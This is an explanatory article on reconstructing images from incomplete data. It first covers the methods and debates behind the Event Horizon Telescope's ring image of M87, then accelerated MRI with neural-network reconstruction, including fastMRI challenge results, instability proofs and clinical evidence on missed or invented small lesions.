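N sites observing together provide (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 independent closure phases and N(N − 3)/2 independent closure amplitudes. Five sites form 10 pairs, which give 10 phases and 10 strengths. Those 20 numbers yield 6 independent closure phases and 5 independent closure amplitudes. The other nine are lost to the unknown errors, five in strength and four in phase (only the differences in phase between sites matter). Three sites would provide one closure phase and no closure amplitudes.

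The surviving closure phases and amplitudes don't reveal the source's position on the sky or its total brightness. They are also noisier than the original readings. If each phase in a triangle has an error of 6°, the closure phase has an error of √3 × 6°, or about 10°. They still contain errors that arise in a pair of telescopes and can't be split into one part for each site. For M87, the collaboration estimated these errors at less than 2° in closure phase and 4% in closure amplitude.

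### Three ways to compute the image

Radio astronomers have used CLEAN since the 1970s. It assumes that the sky is a collection of bright points:

1. Compute a first map from the measured spatial frequencies, with all the others set to zero.
2. Find the brightest point in the map.
3. Subtract a fraction of the pattern that the array would record for a single point there.
4. Repeat until little but noise is left, keeping a list of the points.
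5. Draw each listed point as a smooth spot.

The pattern in step 3, which astronomers call the dirty beam, has a central peak and false side peaks caused by the missing spatial frequencies. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, calculated that the nearest side peaks for M87 lie about 45 µas from the centre and reach more than 70% of the central peak's height. Side peaks that strong can make CLEAN place a point where the sky is empty. Suppose the sky has two real points, each of brightness 10, at 45 µas on either side of an empty spot. Each adds 7 to the empty spot, which appears with a brightness of 14 and becomes the first "source" that CLEAN removes. Users can restrict CLEAN to placing points inside a chosen window, but a window in the wrong place can exclude real light or force it into the wrong position.

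CLEAN also needs corrected phases. In self-calibration, the computer uses the current image to estimate the error at each site, corrects the readings and makes a new image. This works well if the early images are roughly right. Otherwise, these per-site corrections pull the readings towards the wrong image, although they can't alter the closure quantities.

Regularized maximum likelihood is a regularized fit with several types of data and several priors at once. The computer minimizes

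J = Σ α_D χ²_D − Σ β_R S_R

Each χ² compares the image with one type of data, such as closure phases, and is about 1 when the mismatch is no larger than the expected noise. Each S rewards agreement with one prior, such as smoothness or sparsity, and α and β weight these terms. The method can fit the closure quantities directly, so it relies less on self-calibration. But users must choose the weights, and a poor starting image can trap the program, as in ptychography.

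Bayesian imaging treats the prior as a probability for every possible image. For an image x and data y,

log p(x | y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) + constant

The first term on the right measures the fit to the data, and the second is the prior. The result is a large set of plausible images rather than a single best one, so users can see which features all of them share. The spread among the images is only as trustworthy as the prior, because a prior that allowed only rings would make every image a ring, whatever the source looked like.

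### Blind teams and synthetic sources

Nobody had imaged a black hole at this scale before, so there was nothing to compare the first picture with. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration had four teams make images separately and forbade them to discuss their images or the quality of the data, so that they would not influence one another. Two teams mainly used CLEAN and two used regularized maximum likelihood. After seven weeks of working with the data from 11 April, all four submitted images of a ring about 40 µas across that was brighter in the south. The thickness of the ring and the pattern of brightness around it varied considerably between the images.

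Working blind stopped the teams from copying each other, but they all knew that relativity predicts a ring, and their data had the same gaps. The collaboration therefore also tested its imaging on sources whose true shape it knew. It simulated recordings of a ring and a crescent, both 44 µas across, a disk 70 µas across, and two blobs 32 µas apart. It chose these shapes because their readings would rise and fall much like those from M87. It added a faint jet to each shape, along with realistic noise and errors at each telescope site.

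Three programs then reconstructed these sources and M87 with thousands of combinations of settings. To pass, a combination had to produce images of M87 that fit the closure data on all four days. Its images of the synthetic sources also had to match the true images, on average, at least as well as copies of the true images blurred to 25 µas did.

| Program | Method | Combinations tried | Combinations that passed |
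|---|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP | CLEAN | 1,008 | 30 (3%) |
| eht-imaging | Regularized maximum likelihood | 37,500 | 1,572 (4%) |
| SMILI | Regularized maximum likelihood | 10,800 | 529 (5%) |

With the best-scoring settings for each program, all 12 images of M87 (three programs on four days) showed a ring. The programs did not draw a ring whatever the data, since settings chosen without using the disk still produced a disk from the disk's data. DIFMAP's result is weaker than the other two programs' because the collaboration had to add an error allowance of 10% to every reading before any of DIFMAP's images passed the test of fit.

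The collaboration also removed one site at a time from the 11 April data. The ring remained without Hawaii or Mexico, but removing Mexico moved its bright side from the south to the north. Without Chile or Spain, which provide many of the longest separations, the program could no longer recover the ring well. When the collaboration used only closure quantities and ignored the calibrated strengths from every site, the ring kept its diameter and was still brighter in the south.

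### The case against the ring

Miyoshi and colleagues reanalyzed the collaboration's public data and found no ring. They used CLEAN and self-calibration, first assuming that M87 was a single point and then adding a second point where their map looked lopsided. After more than 100 rounds, their image showed a bright core, a knot about 33 µas from it and a fainter spot 83 µas to the west. They also found traces of a jet extending a few thousand µas, in roughly the direction known from other telescopes.

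They think the ring is an artifact of the array. The 2017 observations include no stripes with spacings of 44 to 46 µas and few near 42. The side peaks of the dirty beam lie at almost the same distance from its centre, and the ring's diameter matches both the missing spacings and this distance. They argue that a narrow field of view then shapes this pattern into a ring. When they removed the window that limits the field of view in the collaboration's DIFMAP program, a core and knot appeared instead of the ring. They also report making a 40 µas ring from simulated data of a single point.

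This last test shows that a narrow window can create a ring with some settings, but not that M87's ring arose this way. A single point would give equally strong readings at every spacing and closure phases of zero, whereas M87's readings have two deep dips and many closure phases far from zero. The missing spacings are also weaker evidence against the ring than they seem, because a ring 42 µas wide affects the readings at every spacing, and the array measured near both dips, where the readings contain much of the information about the ring's diameter.

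The two images fit the closure phases about equally well. After averaging the data over three minutes, Miyoshi and colleagues found typical mismatches of 40.5° for their image and 38.5° for the ring on the first two days, and 43.2° and 43.7° on the last two. They are right that a fit of this quality can't prove the ring. Their image matched the strengths of the readings better, but only after self-calibration had adjusted those readings to each image. It also contained thousands of separate points, including a bright patch at the western edge that they say isn't real, and an image with that much freedom can fit errors in the data as well as the source.

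The collaboration's 2019 paper predates this criticism, but some of its tests are relevant. The collaboration had warned that a badly chosen field of view can produce false structure. It argued that bright features outside a narrow field would make the readings vary quickly as the Earth turned, which a compact image couldn't match. In its simulations, none of the accepted settings recovered the faint jet, and leaving the jet out didn't distort the compact source. It is therefore unsurprising that an array with so few short separations between telescopes missed the jet. The simulated disk and two blobs didn't turn into rings, although the simulated telescopes had the same gaps as the real ones.

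Miyoshi and colleagues argue that the last test isn't enough. They say that the DIFMAP program didn't reproduce other shapes correctly when they tried it, and that the collaboration chose settings by how well they recovered the synthetic images, without checking whether those settings also recovered the simulated errors at each site. A follow-up, *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), compares their result with observations at a longer wavelength.

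### Swapping the prior

If the ring came from assumptions about black holes, it should disappear when those assumptions are removed. Feng, Bouman and Freeman (2024) tested this with Bayesian imaging in "Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87* under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors". They trained four neural networks on different collections of pictures and used each network as the prior for the same closure data. One collection contained 45,000 pictures of everyday things such as cars and dogs, and another contained 160,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The other two contained simulated black holes, one with detailed gas flows and the other with simple crescents.

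All four priors led to ring-like images of M87. The prior trained on faces left traces of facial features, most visibly on 10 April, the day with the fewest observations. In some images, the network had rendered the ring as an eye. The prior trained on everyday pictures, which contain many straight edges, gave the ring a corner in tests on a simulated crescent. Training on warped versions of the same pictures removed the corner.

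The face prior also produced two distinct groups of images on three of the four days, a useful warning that it conflicted with the data. On simulated data from two separate blobs, the face prior gave a poor match to the true image, while the prior based on everyday pictures did well. The fit to the data alone would not have revealed this, because both priors fit the closure quantities about equally well.

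These results make it unlikely that a prior favouring black holes created the ring. They don't settle the argument about the field of view, because Feng and colleagues used a field of 128 µas for all four priors and trained the networks on pictures with a compact object in the middle. The western spot that Miyoshi and colleagues reported, 83 µas from the core, would have been outside the frame.

### A ring from closure invariants

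In *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87*, Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2026) widened the field and replaced closure phases and amplitudes with closure invariants. These are a single set of numbers that carries the same information, so users no longer have to decide how much weight to give each type. N sites provide N² − 3N + 1 invariants. Five sites provide 11, which equals the total of 6 closure phases and 5 closure amplitudes.

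Their program, GenDIReCT, uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image step by step, with the closure invariants guiding each step. A second network combines 4,096 of these images into one that fits the measurements. The researchers repeat the whole process about 300 times for each recording and take the median value of each pixel. They trained the program mainly on everyday pictures, plus simple shapes that included rings. Retraining it without the shapes hardly changed the image of M87. They tested each version on simulated data first and made no changes after applying it to the real recordings.

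Lai and colleagues used fields of view of 128, 225 and 450 µas on eight recordings from 2017, 2018 and 2021. For the best recording of each year, the ring had a consistent diameter and orientation in all three fields. The average diameter over all eight recordings was 42.2 ± 1.5 µas. Separately fitting a crescent plus a few smooth blobs to the same invariants gave 42.3 ± 1.1 µas, although that model assumes a ring.

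The ring was less clear in some reconstructions from the weaker recordings. Miyoshi's group used the recording from 5 April 2017 to demonstrate the effect of the field of view, and Lai and colleagues suggest that the recording's sparse coverage or quality explains the result. Miyoshi and colleagues also noticed that the phases in the public data stay steady for only about half a minute on average, so averaging over a whole scan before calculating the closure quantities could introduce errors. Lai and colleagues repeated the calculation using readings about 10 seconds long and found the image robust.

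The 450 µas field includes the core, the knot and the western spot, so the program could have placed light at all three. This is the best available answer to the claim that a narrow field forces the light into a ring, but it is incomplete because Miyoshi and colleagues allowed for light along the jet in a field 55 times wider. The widest images are also coarse, with only 64 pixels across 450 µas. Each pixel covers 7 µas, so the ring is only six pixels wide.

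Observations from later years provide evidence that reanalyzing the 2017 data cannot. A telescope in Greenland joined the array in 2018, and two more, in Arizona and France, joined for the 2021 observations. These additions changed the gaps in the coverage, which changed the dirty beam. In the best recording of each year, the ring's diameter was 43.3 µas in 2017, 42.7 µas in 2018 and 39.9 µas in 2021, while its brightest side moved by about 40 degrees between 2017 and 2018. A black hole's ring should behave this way, since the black hole's mass barely changes in four years but the gas around it is turbulent. If the ring were an artifact of the 2017 gaps, it would have had to persist despite the change in coverage. Most of the telescopes were the same, though, so the three tests aren't fully independent.

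Lai and colleagues estimated the mass from the ring's diameter by dividing 42.2 by 11.0, the typical ratio of ring diameter to GM/(c²D) in simulated black holes. The ratio for the edge of the shadow alone is 10.4. The result is 6.5 ± 0.5 billion solar masses, which agrees with the estimate from the motions of the stars. The mass is less certain than the diameter because the ratio comes from simulations.

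### Features that depend on the method

The recording from 11 April 2017 is the best of that year, and all three groups that found a ring published measurements of it. The direction in the table is the angle of the ring's brightest side, measured from north towards east.

| Method or prior | Diameter (µas) | Width of the ring (µas) | Brightest side | Brightness of the centre, as a share of the ring |
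|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAN, 2019 (DIFMAP) | 40.7 ± 2.6 | 29.0 | 173° | 50% |
| Regularized maximum likelihood, 2019 (eht-imaging) | 41.0 ± 1.4 | 15.5 | 168° | 4% |
| Feng and colleagues, everyday pictures | 42.5 ± 5.3 | 12.4 | 182° | 7% |
| Feng and colleagues, faces | 44.2 ± 5.2 | 13.1 | 162° | 8% |
| Feng and colleagues, simulated gas flows | 42.4 ± 2.7 | 9.3 | 157° | 2% |
| Feng and colleagues, simple crescents | 45.0 ± 2.2 | 18.5 | 169° | 23% |
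| Lai and colleagues | 43.3 ± 1.0 | 16 | 167° | 4% |

The smallest and largest diameters differ by about 10%. The largest comes from the simple crescents, which also fit the data worst. On 10 April, when there was less data, the face prior gave 55 ± 16 µas, so a bad prior can distort even the diameter if the coverage is poor enough.

The widths differ by a factor of three because the ring is narrower than the array can resolve. CLEAN draws each point as a spot 20 µas wide, so a ring 16 µas wide would appear about 26 µas wide in its images (√(16² + 20²)). The prior trained on simulated gas flows gives the thinnest ring because its training images contain thin rings. Physicists can use these widths only as upper limits. The darkness of the centre is even less certain, with values from 2% to 50%, because any blurring spreads light from the ring into the hole.

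All the methods agree that the south of the ring is brighter, although this result depends on data from the telescope in Mexico. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration's images show three bright knots in the lower half of the ring, where the images also vary most with the choice of settings. A smooth crescent fits the data less well than the images do. Adding three blobs to the crescent improves the fit, but the blobs don't always land on the ring. The collaboration could neither confirm nor rule out the knots. Feng and colleagues found a similar problem outside the ring, where a faint patch to the southwest appeared with three of their priors but not with the simple crescents.

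## Reconstructing an MRI scan from a fraction of the data

An MRI scanner can record every spatial frequency it needs, and hospitals skip some of them only to save time. Researchers can therefore test a reconstruction method by scanning a patient in full, deleting part of the data, reconstructing an image from the rest and comparing it with the complete one. Astronomers who image black holes have no complete image for comparison, because they cannot record the spatial frequencies that fall between their telescopes.

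Commercial software now uses neural networks to make up for missing or noisy data, typically shortening hospital scans by a factor of two to four. Trials have mostly found that radiologists reach the same conclusions from the faster scans. There is much less evidence that this holds for very small lesions, which a reconstruction can most easily erase or falsely add.

### How skipped lines fold the image

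The scanner records spatial frequencies line by line, so an image that needs 320 lines at 0.5 seconds each takes 160 seconds. Recording only every fourth line takes 40 seconds. *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018) describes knee scans of this size. The scanner recorded four lines each time it excited the tissue and repeated the cycle every 2.2 to 3 seconds, so 80 cycles took 3 to 4 minutes. A full examination includes several such scans and can easily last more than half an hour.

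The simplest way to deal with the skipped lines is to fill them with zeros and apply the inverse Fourier transform, but this folds the image. Take a strip of four pixels with values 8, 2, 4 and 6, and skip every second spatial frequency. After doubling the brightness to make up for the missing half of the data, the computer gets 12, 8, 12 and 8. Each value is the sum of two pixels half an image apart (8 + 4 and 2 + 6). With R-fold undersampling of an image of length L, the folded image is

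folded(s) = x(s) + x(s + L/R) + x(s + 2L/R) + …

with R terms in all. At fourfold undersampling, four points a quarter of the image apart land on top of one another. Nothing in the folded image shows how to share out the total, so a change that brightens one of the points and darkens another by the same amount lies in the null space.

### Separating the folded points with several coils

Parallel imaging, introduced in the 1990s, uses the fact that each receiving coil picks up nearby tissue more strongly than distant tissue. Suppose the first and third pixels of the strip, with values 8 and 4, have folded together. Coil 1 has a sensitivity of 1 at the first pixel and 0.5 at the third, and coil 2 has the reverse. The coils record

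1 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 10

0.5 × 8 + 1 × 4 = 8

These are two equations with two unknowns, and their only solution is 8 and 4. The computer solves a small problem like this for every set of folded points. A related method, GRAPPA, works on the spatial frequencies instead. It estimates each skipped line from neighbouring lines in all the coils, using weights it calculates from a fully recorded block at the centre of the data. Recording that block lengthens the scan. With every fourth line plus all of the central 16, the scanner records 92 lines instead of 80, so the acceleration is about 3.5 instead of 4.

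Coils that respond alike magnify noise, as any two similar detectors do. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.9 instead of 1 and 0.5, an error in the first reading would change the first pixel about four times as much. Radiologists call the resulting loss the g-factor:

signal-to-noise ratio of fast scan = signal-to-noise ratio of full scan / (g√R)

The factor of √R comes from collecting less data. At R = 4 and g = 1.5, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to a third of its value in a full scan.

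An array of 15 coils could in theory make a scan 15 times faster, but Zbontar and colleagues put the usual clinical limit at two to three times. In *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition*, Knoll, Murrell and colleagues (2020) explain that 15 coils still provide almost twice as many readings as there are pixels at eightfold undersampling, but the coils' views overlap so much that many of the readings are nearly redundant. Reconstructing the image therefore also requires a prior.

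### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing supplies a hand-written prior. In 2007, Lustig, Donoho and Pauly set out what it requires in MRI. The image must be sparse in some form, the gaps in the data must be irregular, and the reconstruction must enforce both sparsity and agreement with the data. The computer minimizes

‖A(x) − y‖² + λ‖Ψx‖₁

Ψ converts the image into coefficients for a set of wavelets (small ripples of different sizes and positions). In a typical scan, most of these coefficients are close to zero. The second term adds up their absolute values, so it favours images that need only a few wavelets.

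The irregular gaps prevent clean folding. If the scanner records every fourth line, a single bright point produces three false copies as bright as itself, and no sparsity rule can be used to pick out the real one. If it records 80 of the 320 lines at random, the same point produces clutter all along the strip, but each false value is typically about a tenth as bright as the point. The computer can then shrink every value by a fixed amount, setting any value smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 1, a value of 5 becomes 4 and a value of 0.6 becomes 0. The computer then compares the result with the recorded data, corrects the mismatch and repeats the process.

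As the program recovers the bright points, it can subtract the clutter they cause and uncover fainter ones. A faint lesion may still fall below the threshold and vanish, so losing small details was already a problem before anyone used neural networks.

### Unrolled networks

An unrolled network keeps this loop but replaces the hand-written rule with a learned one. One iteration has two steps:

z = x_k − η · A*(A(x_k) − y)

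x_(k+1) = z + N_k(z)

The first step is data consistency. A(x_k) predicts the data from the current image, and A* turns the mismatch with the measured data back into an image by transforming it and combining the coils. The number η sets the size of this correction. In the second step, the network N_k adds a learned correction, which may remove folding or noise or restore a sharp edge.

Suppose the scanner measured 10 at one spatial frequency, where the current image predicts 6, and skipped the next frequency, where the image has 0. With a single coil and η = 0.5, the data consistency step moves the 6 to 8 and leaves the 0 unchanged. The network then changes them to 8.5 and 3. In the next round, data consistency raises the 8.5 to 9.25 but can't correct the 3, because the scanner recorded nothing at that frequency. With several coils, the recorded data also constrain the skipped frequencies,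 though less firmly as the acceleration rises.

A conventional algorithm repeats its loop until the image stops changing, while an unrolled one runs a fixed number of rounds, often with a different network in each. To train it, the programmer deletes lines of data from complete scans, runs the rounds, compares the final image with the one from the complete scan, and adjusts all the networks together.

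### Scores in the fastMRI challenges

Few researchers could train such networks until Facebook's AI laboratory and the New York University School of Medicine released fastMRI, a public collection of raw scanner data. Zbontar and colleagues list earlier public sets of raw knee data, the largest of which had 100 scans. fastMRI has 1,594 knee scans and 6,970 brain scans, all fully sampled. Its organizers also ran two public challenges, in which teams reconstructed scans from a quarter or an eighth of the data.

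The fastMRI organizers scored the entries by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and gives 1 for identical images. Panels of radiologists then ranked the best entries. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes the second challenge.

| Challenge | Undersampling | Best average SSIM among finalists | Example of an error in a finalist's image |
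|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, knees | 4-fold | 0.928 | Small bone spur missing |
| 2019, knees | 8-fold | 0.901 | Torn meniscus not clearly visible |
| 2020, brains | 4-fold | 0.964 | False blood vessel |
| 2020, brains | 8-fold | 0.952 | False bright line resembling a fluid-filled cleft |
| 2020, brains, other makers' scanners | 4-fold | 0.940 | False groove or vessel on the brain's surface |

The knee and brain scores can't be compared because the images differ too much. In the knee challenge, the worst eightfold entry with 15 coils scored 0.874, while the best fourfold entry with a simulated single coil scored 0.754. Losing the extra coils therefore lowered scores more than halving the number of lines did.

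The winning entries in 2019 all combined a learned prior with a data-consistency term, and this design dominated again in 2020. The finalists' networks ranged from 841,000 to 200 million adjustable parameters. The largest won all three tracks, but another team nearly matched a rival while using 87% fewer parameters.

All four leading entries in the 2019 fourfold track lost the bone spur. Knoll and colleagues caution that any method might have lost it at that acceleration. They also found no deterioration in a scan of a metal implant at eightfold acceleration, the kind of unusual case that many people expected a network to reconstruct badly.

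The invented features of 2020 are more worrying. Radiologists saw some networks turn an abnormality into what looked like a normal vessel or groove. The images with these errors still had high SSIM scores, because SSIM is averaged over windows across the whole image. A false vessel 3 pixels wide and 20 long affects 234 of the 7 × 7 windows in a 320 × 320 image. Even if the similarity fell to zero in all of them, the average would drop only from 0.964 to 0.962, which is less than the gap between first and second place.

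Harmless differences also lowered SSIM. One team set the empty air around the head to almost zero instead of reproducing its noise, which lowered its score by about 0.3. Still, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the best average ranking from radiologists in 16 of 18 cases. But several radiologists said that none of the eightfold images or those from other makers' scanners would be acceptable.

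### Scores inflated by processed data

The fastMRI organizers released raw data partly because many researchers had been training on images that a scanner had already processed. These researchers applied a Fourier transform to stored images and treated the result as scanner data. Zbontar and colleagues warn that this doesn't recover the original measurements, because most stored images come from accelerated scans and the scanner's software has altered them further.

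Shimron, Tamir, Wang and Lustig showed in 2022 that prior processing of the test data can make an algorithm look more accurate than it is. They tested compressed sensing, another sparsity-based method and a neural network on data with different amounts of prior processing. The measured error fell as the processing increased, by 25 to 48% in some cases, although the algorithms were no better at reconstructing real scans.

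One cause is zero-padding. Scanners often enlarge an image by adding zeros around the recorded frequencies before the Fourier transform. Suppose a scanner recorded 320 lines and its software padded them to 640. A researcher who later keeps 160 of the 640 lines will report fourfold undersampling. But sampling patterns usually concentrate on the centre, where the recorded lines are, so most of the 160 may be recorded lines. If all of them are, the network gets half of the recorded lines, and the true undersampling is only twofold. The other cause that Shimron and colleagues examined is JPEG compression, which removes some of the fine detail that is hardest to reconstruct.

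A reader who sees an impressive score should therefore first check whether the data came from the receiving coils or from an image archive. Raw data solve only part of the problem, because the fastMRI challenges, which used raw data, also simulated faster scans by deleting lines from complete ones. In a scan that is actually faster, the signal may fade differently from line to line. Muckley and colleagues recommend testing on such scans before clinical use.

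### Are learned methods unusually fragile?

*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019, final version 2020), by Antun and colleagues, argues that deep learning typically produces unstable reconstruction methods. The researchers searched for the small disturbances that would do the most damage and found that barely visible changes could cause severe artifacts. Some networks also failed to show a small detail added to the image, and some produced worse images when given more data.

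Gottschling and colleagues trace the problem to pairs of different images that produce nearly identical scanner data. Suppose two images differ by a lesion of size 1, but their data differ by only 0.01. If a network recovers both images to within 0.1, its output must change by at least 0.8 when the data change by 0.01, so it can magnify noise 80-fold. A more stable network that magnifies changes at most 5-fold would produce two outputs that differ by no more than 0.05, so it must be wrong by at least 0.47 on one of the images. It will miss much of the real lesion, invent much of a false one, or do some of both. Their proof also shows that the instability can extend over a whole region of similar measurements, not just one.

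Iagaru and colleagues prove that any sufficiently stable method must invent some small details, as must any method that fits the data and gives nearly the same answer every time. "Small" here is relative to how much the images that fit a scan can differ. They also prove that if a method fits the data and produces only realistic images, the details it invents can't be larger than the biggest difference between realistic images that fit the same scan.

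Other researchers responded by testing older methods in the same way. Genzel, Macdonald and März compared standard networks with a classical method that penalizes changes in brightness, and found that the networks withstood worst-case disturbances about as well as the classical method did. They suspected that training on unrealistically clean simulated data had caused some of the instability in earlier work. In 2021, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel found that trained networks, untrained networks and classical sparsity methods were all vulnerable to worst-case disturbances. All of them also lost similar amounts of accuracy when applied to a different kind of scan. The methods with the best overall scores recovered small details best.

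These replies weaken the charge that neural networks are uniquely fragile. They don't weaken the proofs, which apply to classical reconstructions as well.

It's less clear how much worst-case tests matter in a hospital. Haller and colleagues (2025) argue in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* that noise tailored to fool a network is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. That is a fair objection to tests that search for damaging noise, but the false vessels in the 2020 challenge appeared without any such search. The form of the error also matters, because a classical method often fails by leaving blur or streaks that a radiologist recognises, while a network can produce a convincing but false blood vessel.

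### Do radiologists reach the same conclusions?

An interchangeability study measures how often radiologists would disagree if one read the fast scan instead of the standard one. If two radiologists agree on 85% of knees when both read standard scans, but on 82% when one reads the fast scan, the fast scan has added 3 percentage points of disagreement.

In 2020, Recht, Žbontar, Sodickson and colleagues published the best-known study of this kind. They deleted lines of data from the knee scans of 108 patients and reconstructed the images with a learned model. Six readers looked for torn ligaments and other damage. Switching to the learned reconstruction would have produced conflicting opinions at most 4% of the time for any feature, and all six readers preferred the new images. The shortened scan would be 3.49 times as fast as a full scan. But hospitals don't usually make full scans, and it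 would be 1.88 times as fast as the standard protocol, which already used parallel imaging.

Later studies ran faster scans instead of deleting data. *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI* (2023) reports on 170 patients who had both a conventional and a faster scan. Six radiologists rated the likelihood of torn menisci and ligaments and of abnormal cartilage and bone marrow. The two scans were diagnostically equivalent, and the faster one took just over half as long.

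Studies of brain scans show similar results. In a study of 211 people, 79 of whom had a confirmed stroke, Altmann and colleagues found fast and conventional scans interchangeable on most quality measures, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. Readers were also more confident in their diagnoses with the fast scans.

Lyo and colleagues also concluded that conventional and learned images were equivalent, but their evidence is weaker. Readers scored the learned images slightly above neutral but agreed poorly with one another, with a coefficient between 0.06 and 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. With ratings that inconsistent, a real difference between the two kinds of image could have gone undetected.

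One weakness of even a good interchangeability study is that it compares radiologists with one another, and they may all miss the same tear. Comparing their readings with what a surgeon sees inside the joint is a better test. *Deep learning reconstruction enables 5-minute MRI scans*, in Radiology Business, describes a study of 124 adults who had undergone keyhole knee surgery. The scans used threefold parallel imaging and recorded two slices at once, and a neural network sharpened the result.

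The second weakness is the small sample size. If a network added a dangerous false feature to one scan in 1,000, a study of 170 patients would have only a 16% chance of including even one case.

### What hospitals use

New scanners now commonly include learned reconstruction. *Enhancing resolution and image quality in musculoskeletal MRI using deep learning reconstruction* reports that many versions are already built into clinical machines. *Recent trends in scientific research in chest radiology* lists products from the major manufacturers and separates those that use the physics of the scan from those that process images afterwards.

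| Maker | Product | Type | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon | AiCE | Post-processing | Reducing noise |
| GE | AIR Recon DL | Post-processing | Reducing noise and sharpening |
| Philips | SmartSpeed AI | Physics-driven | Reconstruction and reducing noise |
| Siemens | Deep Resolve Boost | Physics-driven | Shortening scans |
| Siemens | Deep Resolve Sharp | Post-processing | Finer detail |
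| United Imaging | uAIFI DeepRecon | Physics-driven | Reducing noise and sharpening |

Most of these tools fall into class II in the United States or class IIa in Europe, the categories for moderate risk. The maker of a class II device can usually get clearance by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Clearance is therefore much weaker evidence than a trial that counts missed diagnoses.

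Independent companies sell programs that work on finished images from any scanner. Haller and colleagues show one of them improving a brain scan from a 19-year-old machine with a field of 1 tesla. Weaker magnets produce weaker signals, so noise reduction can help low-field scanners the most. Hyperfine's Swoop, a portable brain scanner, has a field of only 0.064 tesla, about a fiftieth of that in a 3-tesla hospital machine. The US Food and Drug Administration first cleared it in 2020 and cleared a version with learned reconstruction in 2021.

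Hospitals save less time than the acceleration figures suggest, because patients still have to get on and off the table. A study of 7,346 examinations on ten scanners looked at two tools. One cut scanning time by up to 53% and the time patients spent in the room by up to 41%. The other cut scanning time by up to 27% but hardly changed the time in the room. Some users prefer to use the gain to produce better images. *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla* (Deppe, Lerchbaumer and colleagues, 2026) compared 75 standard examinations designed for speed with 75 that used learned reconstruction and were designed for image quality.

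Hospitals still accelerate MRI scans much less than researchers can. In *Patricia Johnson on deep learning MRI aesthetics and building confidence*, an interview from CAI2R, New York University's imaging research centre, Johnson describes images from scans accelerated fourfold as essentially indistinguishable from clinical ones. Tenfold acceleration is possible, but the images would not look as good.

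### Small lesions

Haller and colleagues reviewed 93 studies of commercial tools, covering about 12,000 patients. Almost all the studies rated overall image quality, but only 29% clearly analysed small lesions, and the share was 22% among studies of the scanner makers' own tools. The reviewers requested the studies from the companies, so unfavourable results may be missing. One reviewer runs an AI company, and another holds stock or options in a company that sells such software.

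One of the studies that did look for small lesions involved 33 patients with 94 brain metastases. Readers missed five of the metastases on the accelerated scans, mostly faint ones less than 4 millimetres across. With a sample of 94, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. The study also used an unusual protocol that gave up detail without saving time, so readers might have missed fewer with a better one. Missing one metastasis may not change the treatment of a patient with many known ones, but it could matter a great deal for a patient with no others.

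Haller and colleagues also show several probable tiny metastases that disappeared from a follow-up scan made with a commercial tool and reappeared on the next standard scan. A doctor who saw only the middle scan could have concluded that the treatment was working. In another patient, a commercial method shortened a scan from 3 minutes 38 seconds to 45 seconds, and several small white-matter lesions became harder to see.

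Even so, the reviewers think hallucinations are probably rare at the twofold to fourfold acceleration that hospitals normally use. Hakim and colleagues' study of Deep Resolve Boost, which Iagaru and colleagues quote, gives reason to doubt this. The accelerated scans had good or fair quality in 94.5% of cases, but new artifacts appeared in 84.8% of the sequences. Not all artifacts look like disease, so this isn't the rate of invented lesions. In at least two patients, though, false bright areas in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for real abnormalities. The researchers ruled them out by checking other scans from the same examination, including detailed three-dimensional ones.

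In Siemens's *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, Zeller explains that the images from the company's Deep Resolve Boost software have to agree with the raw data, but that the software tends to smooth areas that would otherwise be very noisy. This can mislead radiologists, because it removes the noise that would show them the data are poor. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* reports that too much smoothing can imitate a sign of cancer in one area of the prostate and hide subtle findings near the edge of the gland.

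Some recent results favour the learned methods. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) studied 47 patients and found that a network that also increases resolution had an advantage over another learned reconstruction. They didn't compare it with a conventional reconstruction, so the result doesn't show that either method beats a standard scan. *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* reports sharper edges in eye socket scans of 25 patients, with scans shortened by up to 75%, but no significant difference in readers' confidence about lesions. The more experienced of the two readers preferred the conventional images for seeing structure inside the tissue.

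Reconstruction can change measurements even when it doesn't add or remove any structures in the image. In patients with multiple sclerosis, one learned method made the whole brain measure 0.9% smaller on average and the thalamus, a structure deep inside it, 4% larger. Healthy people in studies of brain shrinkage lose about 1% of their brain volume a year. Changing the reconstruction method between two annual scans could therefore look like almost a year of normal loss.

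Radiologists often can't check a suspicious feature against a slower scan because the fast one has replaced it. They can still look at the unenhanced image if the tool processes finished images, but they may not have access to it if the tool is built into the scanner.

### Unfamiliar scanners

In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, teams trained networks on Siemens scans, then used them to reconstruct scans from GE and Philips machines. Most networks did reasonably well on the Philips scans but poorly on the GE scans, largely because of how the scanners saved their files. All three makes record extra samples along each line, but the GE scanners had discarded theirs before saving. Muckley and colleagues have seen SSIM fall by 0.1 to 0.4 when users don't correct for this. One type of GE brain scan also had a different contrast from its counterpart in the training data.

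Clinical tests across several makes of scanner are still small. *Highly accelerated knee magnetic resonance imaging using deep neural network (DNN)–based reconstruction* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) included 45 people divided among three 3-tesla scanners, about 15 per scanner. Fifteen people are enough to reveal a gross failure, such as the one with GE's files, but not an occasional missing lesion.

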